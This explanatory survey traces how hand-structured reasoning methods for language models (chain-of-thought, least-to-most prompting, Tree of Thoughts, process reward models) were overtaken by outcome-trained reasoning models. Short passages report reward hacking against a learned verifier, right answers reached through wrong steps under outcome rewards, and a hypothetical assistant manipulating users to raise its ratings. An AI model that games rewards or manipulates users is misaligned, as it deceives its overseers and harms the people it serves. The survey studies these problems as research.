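# Hand-structured reasoning methods and the outcome-trained models that overtook them

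## What was structured by hand and what replaced it

From 2022 to 2024, researchers who wanted language models to solve harder problems mostly added structure from outside the model, by writing prompts that split a question into parts, building searches over partial solutions and training separate models to grade each step. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model that had learned by trial and error to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with a comparable model and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). These models and their successors overtook the hand-structured methods in mathematics, programming and science. People disagree about what this implies, particularly those who hope to keep advanced AI systems under control by having humans decide, or at least inspect, how a problem is divided.

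### Language models and chains of thought

A language model estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, adjusting its parameters to give the highest possible probability to the token that actually came next. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as minimising −Σ log P(next token | everything before it). A model with only this training is a base model. Whatever developers do afterwards is post-training, which *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides into imitation of good answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

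People steer a language model with a prompt, the text that it has to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question or an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before it, and until 2022 those examples usually paired a question with a bare answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added written working, called a chain of thought, to the examples. One test question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example with a bare answer, but when the same example included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

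The group wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all of its arithmetic tests. One test was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had commissioned the problems from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. With the eight examples, PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, solved 56.9% of GSM8K, up from 17.9%. Small models gained nothing, and the benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters.

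Two control experiments narrow down why this works. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as long as the equation it would have needed, which gave it extra computation but no words. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. In both, the model did about as well as with the plain prompt, so the gain seems to depend on working the problem out in language before answering. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in training. A model they fine-tuned to write only final answers solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when the steps were included.

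*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) suggests that most of the gain from worked examples did not depend on people showing the model how to divide a problem. Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the question, then used a second prompt to extract the answer from the model's response. With an OpenAI model of the time, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples took the same model to 48.7%.

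### Where people can impose structure

Researchers can add structure through the prompt, a search over partial solutions, or the reward used in training. The apple problem is too easy to need any of these, so it is a convenient example for showing what each one does.

A person can prompt the model to first work out how many apples remained after lunch, and then how many there were after the purchase. Least-to-most prompting (2022) automates some of this by having the model list the subquestions itself and answer them in order.

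In a search method, a program has the model write several possible next lines, perhaps "23 − 20 = 3", "23 + 6 = 29" and "20 + 6 = 26", scores them, and continues only from the promising ones. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, is the best-known example. A person has to decide how much counts as one step, how many branches to keep and how to score them, and can decide wrongly. A scoring rule that requires the 20 for lunch to be subtracted first would discard "23 + 6 = 29", although 29 − 20 also gives 9.

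The reward matters only if someone trains the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model samples many answers to a question, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In the simplest version that Kumar and colleagues describe, the update for each token is proportional to G − b, the total reward minus a baseline. Suppose the model attempts the apple problem 16 times and reaches the right answer, 9, in four of them. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the baseline is the average reward of 0.25, then G − b is +0.75 for every token in the four right attempts and −0.25 for every token in the other twelve.

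An outcome reward depends only on the final result. An answer checker, a fixed rule or program that tests the answer, can supply it. For GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number, the checker only has to compare two strings. For code, it runs the program against tests. A step-level reward, also called a process reward, scores the individual lines of the solution.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not constrain the steps the model takes to get there. The model may subtract first or add first, check its work, or abandon an attempt and start again. It may also write that 23 − 20 = 4 and 4 + 6 = 9. The two mistakes cancel, so the checker accepts the 9 and the update reinforces both wrong steps. A step-level reward would have caught the first mistake. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022)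 track such cases as trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. They worry about these errors more than about wrong answers because checking the answer cannot filter them out.

Wei and colleagues checked 50 right answers from one of their models and found that two were right by coincidence. That rate is low, but nobody had trained the model to maximize right answers. Grading individual steps is expensive. Uesato and colleagues had no program that could reliably judge an intermediate step, so they paid people to label the steps, then used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct.

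### Sampling many answers

Much of the evidence from both periods involves sampling several answers from a model, and what the scores measure depends on how those answers are used.

Majority voting, or self-consistency, takes the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought per problem and raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no further training and no human labels. Voting can work even when the model is usually wrong. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model is right 30% of the time, and the right answer still gets the most votes if the wrong ones are scattered over many values. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win. Voting also needs answers that a program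 can match with one another, so it doesn't suit proofs or essays.

Best-of-N sampling keeps whichever of N solutions a reward model ranks highest. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether it reached the right answer, and trained an outcome reward model, which they called a verifier, to predict the label. Choosing the solution the verifier ranked highest among 100 new ones raised accuracy about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. With one of the smaller models, though, accuracy rose only up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Their explanation is that a large enough pool will contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

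This is an early and mild case of reward hacking, or scoring highly on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It arose from selection alone, since no model had been trained to score well with the verifier. Training against a learned reward optimizes the score much harder, and DeepSeek gave reward hacking as a reason for using fixed rules instead of reward models on its reasoning tasks.

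Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so it ignores the problem of picking out the correct answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Their programming model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

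Those extra points are of little use to anyone who cannot recognise the right answer. A further-tuned version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems in 100 tries. When the researchers submitted only the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single try. Training could therefore raise a model's single-try score a good deal without teaching it anything new, by turning an answer it finds once in a hundred tries into its usual one.

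### From January 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Work | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting (Wei and colleagues) | The worked examples in the prompt |
| March 2022 | Majority voting (Wang and colleagues) | The rule for choosing among samples |
| May 2022 | "Let's think step by step" (Kojima and colleagues) | One sentence in the prompt |
| May 2022 | Least-to-most prompting | The routine of listing subquestions and answering them in order |
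| November 2022 | Step-level and outcome feedback compared (Uesato and colleagues) | The grading of each step, in the step-level versions |
| May 2023 | Tree of Thoughts | The size of a step, the scoring and the search |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | The reward, which OpenAI did not describe |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*) | For reasoning tasks, mainly a check on the final answer |

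On the 2024 papers of AIME, a demanding mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% with a single sample, 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples, so the older selection methods still improved scores after the new training.

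Decomposition also survived, but the model now chose the steps, which a prompt or a program had chosen before. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to break down tricky steps into simpler ones", and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the new models as "a specialized extension of the chain of thought prompting pattern". DeepSeek deliberately left this choice to the model in its first version, R1-Zero. The format required some reasoning followed by an answer, but the developers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model could discover. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026) credits o1 with popularising reasoning models and DeepSeek with publishing details of a recipe for training them.

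By December 2026, reasoning models are the norm. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, finds fast progress. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models remain weaker where success takes judgment, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

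### The question in dispute

This history may count against training schemes in which humans fix or oversee the decomposition. The best-known proposal of this sort is iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by splitting them up and passing the parts to copies of a model, which then learns to imitate the result. The case against such schemes draws on the bitter lesson, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, a pattern that hand-written decompositions seem to fit.

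The defence of human-structured training is that it is aimed largely at questions where nobody can check the answer, while reasoning models made their gains where a checker could. Uesato and colleagues valued step-level feedback partly because the people who give it have to understand the steps, which may help them notice a system that reaches attractive results by deceptive means. That benefit can make a method worth having even if it loses on exam scores. And if methods in which a human chooses how to split a task fail, that is little evidence against methods in which a human inspects a split the model chose.

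Experiments on prompts and step labels mostly hold the model fixed and vary the structure around it. They can show that a given structure helped a given model, usually one from 2022 or 2023, but not how the same model would have done after a different kind of training. Developers' accounts cover the systems that overtook hand-structured methods, but developers choose what to disclose. When a release changes the data, the reward and the amount of computation together, its results cannot show which change mattered.

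Direct comparisons on a shared test can show which system scores higher but seldom why, because the systems tend to differ in their base model and in how much text they generate. The amount of text can vary enormously even for a single model. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 160 million tokens on a set of benchmarks with reasoning switched on and 7.4 million with it off, scoring 71 and 55 respectively. Controlled studies, which change one ingredient of training at a time, come closest to identifying causes. They usually rely on small models and problems with checkable answers, so applying their results to the largest systems, or to questions whose answers can't be checked, requires an extra assumption. Similarly, a proof about which reward makes learning easier applies to real training only as far as its assumptions do.

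## Prompts that split a problem into parts

Chain-of-thought examples help less when the new problem is longer than the examples. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* with the simple task of joining the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". Long lists require no more skill than short ones. Given a chain-of-thought prompt with one solved two-word list and one solved three-word list, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 84.2% of four-word lists but only 31.8% of twelve-word lists.

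### Least-to-most prompting

Least-to-most prompting takes its name from educational psychology, where a teacher gives a learner a graded series of prompts. The method has two stages, both of which use worked examples in the prompt without training the model.

In the decomposition stage, the prompt shows how to break some sample problems into easier ones, and the model then lists subproblems for the new problem. In the solving stage, a program gives the model those subproblems one at a time. Each prompt contains some solved examples, followed by the subproblems the model has already answered and their answers, and then the next subproblem. The original problem comes last, when the prompt already contains most of the work needed to solve it.

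For the list "worm, jackson, widow, car", the model first solves "worm, jackson" and gets "mn". It then adds the last letter of "widow" to get "mnw" and the last letter of "car" to get "mnwr". Each of these steps adds only one letter to the previous answer. With this method, the same model solved 94.0% of four-word lists and 74.0% of twelve-word lists.

A list of twelve words takes eleven joins. If errors are independent, 74.0% accuracy over eleven joins implies about 97% accuracy per join, and the result for four-word lists implies about 98%. So the model was nearly as reliable at each step in a long list as in a short one, which is the aim of decomposition, but the errors still accumulated. The group inspected 20 failures on twelve-word lists and found that 19 involved a bad join, usually a dropped or repeated letter.

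Least-to-most prompts contain extra text, which alone might have improved accuracy. To test this, the group gave the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples, making it more than four times as long as the two-example least-to-most prompt. Chain-of-thought accuracy on twelve-word lists rose only to 38.4%.

The most striking result came from SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. In SCAN's length split, the test commands require longer action sequences than any in the training set, and ordinary neural networks do badly on it. Zhou and colleagues wrote eight examples of how to split a command and fourteen of how to translate one. Given "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right", the model listed four shorter commands and then worked up to the whole:

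1. "Jump left" means a left turn and a jump.
2. "Jump around left" means doing that four times.
3. "Jump around left thrice" means doing the result three times, so twelve turns and twelve jumps.
4. "Walk opposite right" means two right turns and a walk.
5. The full command joins the answers to steps 3 and 4, which makes 27 actions.

No answer among the fourteen translation examples is longer than eight actions. (The model wrote the repetitions as multiplications, and a script expanded them afterwards.)

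Least-to-most prompting solved 99.7% of the length split. A chain-of-thought prompt with the same fourteen translation examples, but no decomposition stage, solved 16.2%. With that prompt, the model tended to mishandle nested repetitions. For "walk and walk around left thrice", it produced the four turns and walks for "walk around left" but did not repeat them three times. Least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 test commands, and the model had split all 13 correctly.

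### How much survives on less regular problems

SCAN is an unusually regular language, so Zhou and colleagues' results on GSM8K and DROP, reported later in the same paper, are a better guide to how the method performs on other tasks. GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems from the previous section. DROP is a reading test, from which they used the questions with numerical answers. The table gives accuracy for the same model throughout.

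| Test | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length split | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Last letters, twelve words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| DROP, football passages | 59.56% | 73.42% |
| DROP, other passages | 74.77% | 82.45% |
| GSM8K, problems of five or more steps | 39.07% | 45.23% |
| GSM8K, all problems, one example in the prompt | 60.87% | 62.39% |
| GSM8K, all problems, several examples from its training set | 68.61% | 68.01% |

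The gain was small on GSM8K as a whole. With one two-step example in the prompt, least-to-most prompting did slightly worse than chain of thought on two-step problems and clearly better only on those with five or more steps. When the group wrote better prompts for both methods, the overall advantage disappeared. Most test problems then needed no more steps than the examples, so decomposition had less of a difference in difficulty to overcome. The gain was larger on DROP, probably because most of its questions are trivial to split, the group suggests.

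Zhou and colleagues also found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed if a person wrote the decomposition. This suggests that the model struggled to split the problems, since it could handle the parts. But the group adds that anyone who can break a maths problem into parts they know how to solve has in effect solved it, so a person who has to do this for each hard problem doesn't save much work by using the method.

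A prompt that shows the model how to split one kind of problem does not teach it to split another. The group reports that examples of splitting word problems do not help with a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which needs a new prompt that shows how to split commonsense questions.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by an overlapping team, shows how much work it can take to adapt a prompting method to a new task. The team wanted to move the method from SCAN, which has about 20 grammar rules and 20 words, to CFQ, a test of translating English questions into database queries. CFQ's English sentences are harder to split than SCAN's commands, and its more than 50 types and relations are too many to illustrate in one prompt. A phrase can also need different translations in different sentences, so the model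 cannot translate the parts in isolation and join them up.

The team replaced the single decomposition prompt with a series of prompts that identify clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. They drew a pool of 1,000 examples from the training data and wrote rules that select 4 to 35 of them for each question, based on its grammar. The method scored 95.0% on CFQ, above the previous best of 90.9%, which had required a specialised architecture and the full training set. With what the team calls minimal changes, it also scored 99.2% on COGS, another translation test, though people picked the pool of 89 examples for that test by hand.

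So decomposition can work on richer language if people redesign it. On 500 CFQ questions, the redesigned method scored 94.4% and chain of thought 87.2%, a gap of about 7 points, compared with more than 80 on SCAN. The gap was much smaller partly because this chain-of-thought prompt was stronger, as it also used examples selected for each question and took a majority vote over 16 answers.

### Tree of Thoughts

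In least-to-most prompting, the model fixes its list of subproblems before solving any of them. In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023) observe that this works for problems with a clear-cut structure but not for the Game of 24, where most of the difficulty is in choosing the steps. The player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Sel and colleagues estimate that any four numbers allow nearly 13,000 different expressions.

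Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used this game to test their tree search in *Tree of Thoughts*. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began to study problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Applying the method to a language model requires four design choices.

One design choice in Tree of Thoughts is the size of a thought, the piece of text that the search treats as a single step. A thought should be small enough that the model can write several different and promising ones, but large enough that it can judge whether each one helps. Yao and colleagues chose one equation for the Game of 24, one word for a small crossword, and a whole plan for a short piece of creative writing.

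The generator produces candidates for the next thought. If there are many good ways to continue, as when planning a piece of writing, the program can sample the model several times independently. If there are few, asking for a list in a single prompt works better because it avoids duplicates.

The evaluator scores the partial solutions. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used a hand-programmed rule, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a trained one. In Tree of Thoughts, the language model scores the partial solutions itself, using another prompt. It either rates each one separately or compares several and votes for the best.

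The search algorithm uses the scores to choose which partial solutions to extend. Breadth-first search extends every partial solution it has kept, scores the results and keeps the best b, where b is the breadth of the tree. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until that branch ends or its score drops too low, then backs up to try another.

For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search with three steps of one equation each. Given the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program asks the model for possible first equations, which might include "13 − 9 = 4", leaving 4, 4 and 10, and "4 + 9 = 13", leaving 10, 13 and 13. It then asks the model three times whether each set of leftovers can reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". From 4, 4 and 10, the model can find a solution by looking a step or two ahead. The numbers 10, 13 and 13 cannot make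 24, so a good evaluator drops that branch. At the next step, "10 − 4 = 6" leaves 4 and 6, and the last equation is 4 × 6 = 24, which gives the full solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

A model writing a single chain of thought cannot go back and try a different step. If it starts with "4 + 9", it can no longer solve the puzzle. About 60% of the chains the group sampled had failed by the end of the first equation.

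### The Game of 24 results and their price

The group tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 100 fairly hard games from a website that ranks games by how long people take to solve them. Direct answers succeeded 7.3% of the time and chains of thought 4.0%. A majority vote over 100 chains reached 9.0%. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% of the games with a breadth of 1 and 74% with a breadth of 5.

Yao and colleagues also report a pass@100 of 49% for chains of thought. A real system could achieve that score in this game, because a few lines of code can evaluate each expression and pick out a right answer.

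The search costs much more than a single answer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that it involves about 70 partial solutions per game, with four calls to the model for each, or roughly 280 calls where a chain of thought needs one. Because many of the calls are short, they estimate the overall cost at about 100 times that of a plain answer. The difference is smaller when the tree is compared with 100 chains of thought. Yao and colleagues report about 5,500 generated tokens and $0.74 per game for the tree, and 6,700 tokens and $0.47 for the 100 chains. The tree solved 50% more games with about the same amount of generated text.

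It is less clear whether the tree search caused the improvement. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the same 100 games and asked for a direct answer up to 150 times, until an exact checker accepted one. This solved 70% of the games without splitting or search, close to the 74% that Tree of Thoughts solved. Yao and colleagues had solved only 33% with 100 direct answers per game. Fifty more attempts seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the prompt or the version of GPT-4 probably mattered too. But if changing the prompt or version can nearly close the gap between direct answers and Tree of Thoughts, that gap is weak evidence that the tree itself helps.

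Stechly and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the evaluator. When GPT-4 checked its own finished answers in place of the exact checker, performance fell in almost all their tests, largely because the model rejected correct solutions. Yao and colleagues found a similar problem in crosswords, where GPT-4 mistook some rare words for errors and abandoned branches that contained them. Their search solved 4 of 20 crosswords with this pruning. Without it, the search also found correct solutions to 4, including 3 that the pruned search had missed. Pruning still helped overall, because without it the program usually failed to pick the finished grid as its answer.

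On a wider range of problems, elaborate methods tend to have a smaller advantage when every method gets the same amount of computation. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compares seven strategies on five datasets with five models, including GPT-4, and accounts for the computation each strategy uses. Chain of thought with majority voting proved highly competitive. The Game of 24 is an exception that suits Tree of Thoughts, because right answers are too rare to win a vote and the model can often recognise a bad start.

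The game also suits any method that discards branches. According to *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), a search that skips states containing nothing new could ignore 88.2% of the game's states on average. Real problems seldom allow so much pruning, and Yao and colleagues saw far smaller gains on ordinary tests. For GSM8K they used a generic version. GPT-4 wrote five strategies, voted for one, wrote five solutions based on it and voted again. This solved 90 of 100 problems, against 86 for chain of thought. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, the scores were 83 and 82. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the generic version also used many more samples.

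### What people supplied

These experiments are good evidence that a suitable split can bring out abilities that a model has but fails to use when it answers in one go. The accuracy of code-davinci-002 on SCAN rose from 16.2% to 99.7% with no change to its parameters, so the model must already have been able to carry out nearly all the small translations but lacked a way to organise them.

People who knew the tasks well designed the splits. Zhou and colleagues say they intended their fourteen translation examples to cover the whole meaning of SCAN's commands. Those examples include all eight words that modify or connect actions in SCAN, from "twice" to "after". One of the eight decomposition examples, "look around right thrice and walk", has almost the same shape as the command worked through above. The test commands were new and much longer, but the prompt had covered every rule they used.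 The test therefore fairly measures whether a model can recombine rules it has seen, but it is a poor guide to how the method would perform on problems whose rules nobody has written down.

For the Game of 24, people made each thought one equation, and combining four numbers always takes exactly three equations. They also wrote the prompts that propose and rate the steps, chose the three ratings and set the breadth of the search. The crossword and the writing task each needed different choices. In 2026, Fricke, Malberg and Groh still complained in *Framework of Thoughts* that most such methods require users to define a fixed structure for each type of problem.

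Even within the game, the score depends on these choices and on the underlying model. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% with a different search rule and fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts. Fricke and colleagues reran Tree of Thoughts on the same 100 games with GPT-4o, a later and cheaper model than the original GPT-4, and got 63%, or 66% after an automatic search for better settings. Yao and colleagues got only 19% with the weaker GPT-3.5. They got 64% when GPT-4 proposed the equations and GPT-3.5 rated them, but 31% with the roles reversed. The structure was the same, so most of the performance came from having a model that could propose good steps.

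These studies don't establish whether one way of splitting a problem can work for many kinds of problem. The splits tested here probably don't, since the word-problem prompt failed on common-sense questions and the SCAN method had to be rebuilt for CFQ. The studies also provide little evidence about whether such prompts help a model that has learned to reason at length. Later tests examined that question with Medprompt, a prompting method for medical questions, among others.

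Sel and colleagues moved the search from an external program into the prompt, a partial step towards models that learn to split problems through training. They wrote out examples of their own attempts at the game, including dead ends and returns to earlier steps, and had the model imitate the process in one continuous answer. This outperformed Tree of Thoughts with far fewer tokens. In some runs the model searched more efficiently than the algorithm in the examples, so at least part of the skill did not come from the human pattern. Their examples kept an advantage over plain and chain-of-thought prompts even after fine-tuning, but none of these experiments used reinforcement learning to let a model find its own way of searching. Yao and colleagues left training to future work and suggested fine-tuning models to weigh alternatives for the next paragraph instead of only predicting the next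 token. Others later trained models to write out their own tree searches.

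## Rewarding each reasoning step in the experiments of 2022 and 2023

In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 judged partial solutions without being trained to, and it sometimes rejected good ones. Other researchers trained process reward models (PRMs) to judge the steps. The two main experiments, at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, compared PRMs with outcome reward models (ORMs), which learn only from final answers. DeepMind's researchers found that labeling each step made little difference to accuracy, while OpenAI's found a large benefit and argued that grading the reasoning could make models both safer and more capable.

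### From step labels to a score

To collect labels, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a GSM8K problem, a reference solution and a solution from their model, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. The steps before the mistake got the label "correct", and the mistaken step and everything after it got "incorrect". Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, the group had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

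A PRM is a language model with further training on such labels. After each step of a solution, it outputs a probability r that the solution is correct so far. If the label y is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", training minimises the sum over all steps of

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

For a step labeled "incorrect", a predicted probability of 0.9 that the step is correct gives a loss of 2.30, while a prediction of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.36, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

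An ORM can use the same formula with different labels. In the DeepMind version, every step gets the label 1 if the solution ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. So partway through a solution, an ORM estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, while a PRM estimates the chance that nothing has gone wrong yet.

Best-of-N sampling needs one score per solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used the probability that every step is correct, which they computed by multiplying the step scores. A three-step solution with step scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30 gets 0.28. Another with 0.90 for each step gets 0.73 and ranks higher, although two of its steps score slightly lower. This ranking makes sense because a single bad step usually ruins a mathematical argument.

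Multiplying the step scores also penalises longer solutions. Five steps scored at 0.98 each give 0.90, but twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, though the choice made little difference in OpenAI's main test, where accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

### Right answers for wrong reasons on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model with different kinds of supervision. The most outcome-based version started from a prompt with five worked examples. The researchers sampled the model's solutions to the training problems, fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. The most process-based version imitated the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K.

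Other versions used a reward model to choose what the language model would learn from. With an ORM, the language model learned from the highest-scoring of 96 full solutions. With a PRM, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best one and continued from there. At test time, the researchers drew 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a reward model.

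| Training | Final choice | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answer checks | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then answer checks | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
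| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The two kinds of supervision led to similar error rates on final answers. Answer checks gave 23.5% error and imitation 22.3%, or 16.6% and 14.8% when an ORM helped choose the answer. Answer checks also took much less human effort, because they require only a number for each problem, while imitation requires a full written solution.

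The reasoning differed more. In the group's main comparison, the lowest trace error was 12.4% for models that started from the prompt and trained directly on final answers, and 3.8% for what the group calls its best process-based method. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. Asked how many masks he uses every two days, a model trained on answer checks correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

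These trace error rates are rough estimates, because the two people who graded 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model often disagreed about whether a solution contained a mistake. The low end of each range counts only solutions that both graders faulted, and the high end counts those that at least one faulted. The ranges for the two headline figures overlap, but the process-based method had the lower error rate by either measure, with 0.5% against 2.1% when both graders had to agree and 7.1% against 22.8% when one was enough.

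More seriously, the headline comparison changes two things at once, because the 3.8% model had imitated human solutions before it learned from PRM scores. Another model that started the same way but then trained on answer checks had a trace error of 3.7% when an ORM chose its answers. The low trace error therefore seems to come more from the human-written solutions than from the step-level reward. Training on answer checks also did not clearly damage what the model had learned from imitation. With majority voting, it moved trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is within the noise.

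Although the ORM was trained only on outcome labels, its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the outcome labels (77%). The group suspects that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer in order to check it. This would explain why rewarding the prompted model with ORM scores instead of answer checks cut its trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

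They warn that mathematics may be unusual, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict whether the answer is correct also learns to spot mistakes. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. An assistant that manipulates its users might get higher satisfaction ratings, and nothing in those ratings would train a reward model to mark the manipulation as a mistake.

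### 800,000 labels on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. Their generator, a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to write one step per line, produced the solutions.

Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. They saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. They stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had.

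The group mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. They then retrained the PRM and repeated the process, for ten rounds in all. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same performance.

PRM800K includes most of MATH's test problems, so the group evaluated on the remaining 500. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each and had a reward model pick one. The PRM's choice had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew as the number of samples increased.

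A good reward model can find correct solutions even when they are very rare. In one problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100° to −√3 takes a long series of trigonometric identities. The generator solved it in about one of every thousand attempts, but the process reward model (PRM) still ranked a correct derivation first.

The PRM also made mistakes. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted 5 favourable outcomes out of 30, but there are 10, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either. The probability is therefore 1/3, not 1/6, and the PRM missed the error.

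The training sets for the large models were too different for a fair comparison. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, while the PRM learned from solutions picked because they were hard to judge. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models, using about 200 times less computation for pretraining. They gave three sets of reward models identical solutions, and used the large PRM in place of human labellers:

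- One set got the large PRM's label for every step up to the first mistake.
- One set learned only whether the large PRM had found a mistake anywhere in the solution.
- One set learned only whether the final answer was right.

Step labels did best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, which is the study's best evidence for step-level supervision. The first two sets differed only in whether the labels showed where the mistake was, so that information must have been useful. The group's explanation is that someone who learns only that a long solution is wrong still has to find the mistake. Labels from final answers did worst, apparently because they mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

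The small models, though, learned from the judgments of another model that had been trained on human step labels. The experiment shows that step labels help when the labeller is fairly reliable, but it is weaker evidence of how they would compare if human labellers often missed mistakes.

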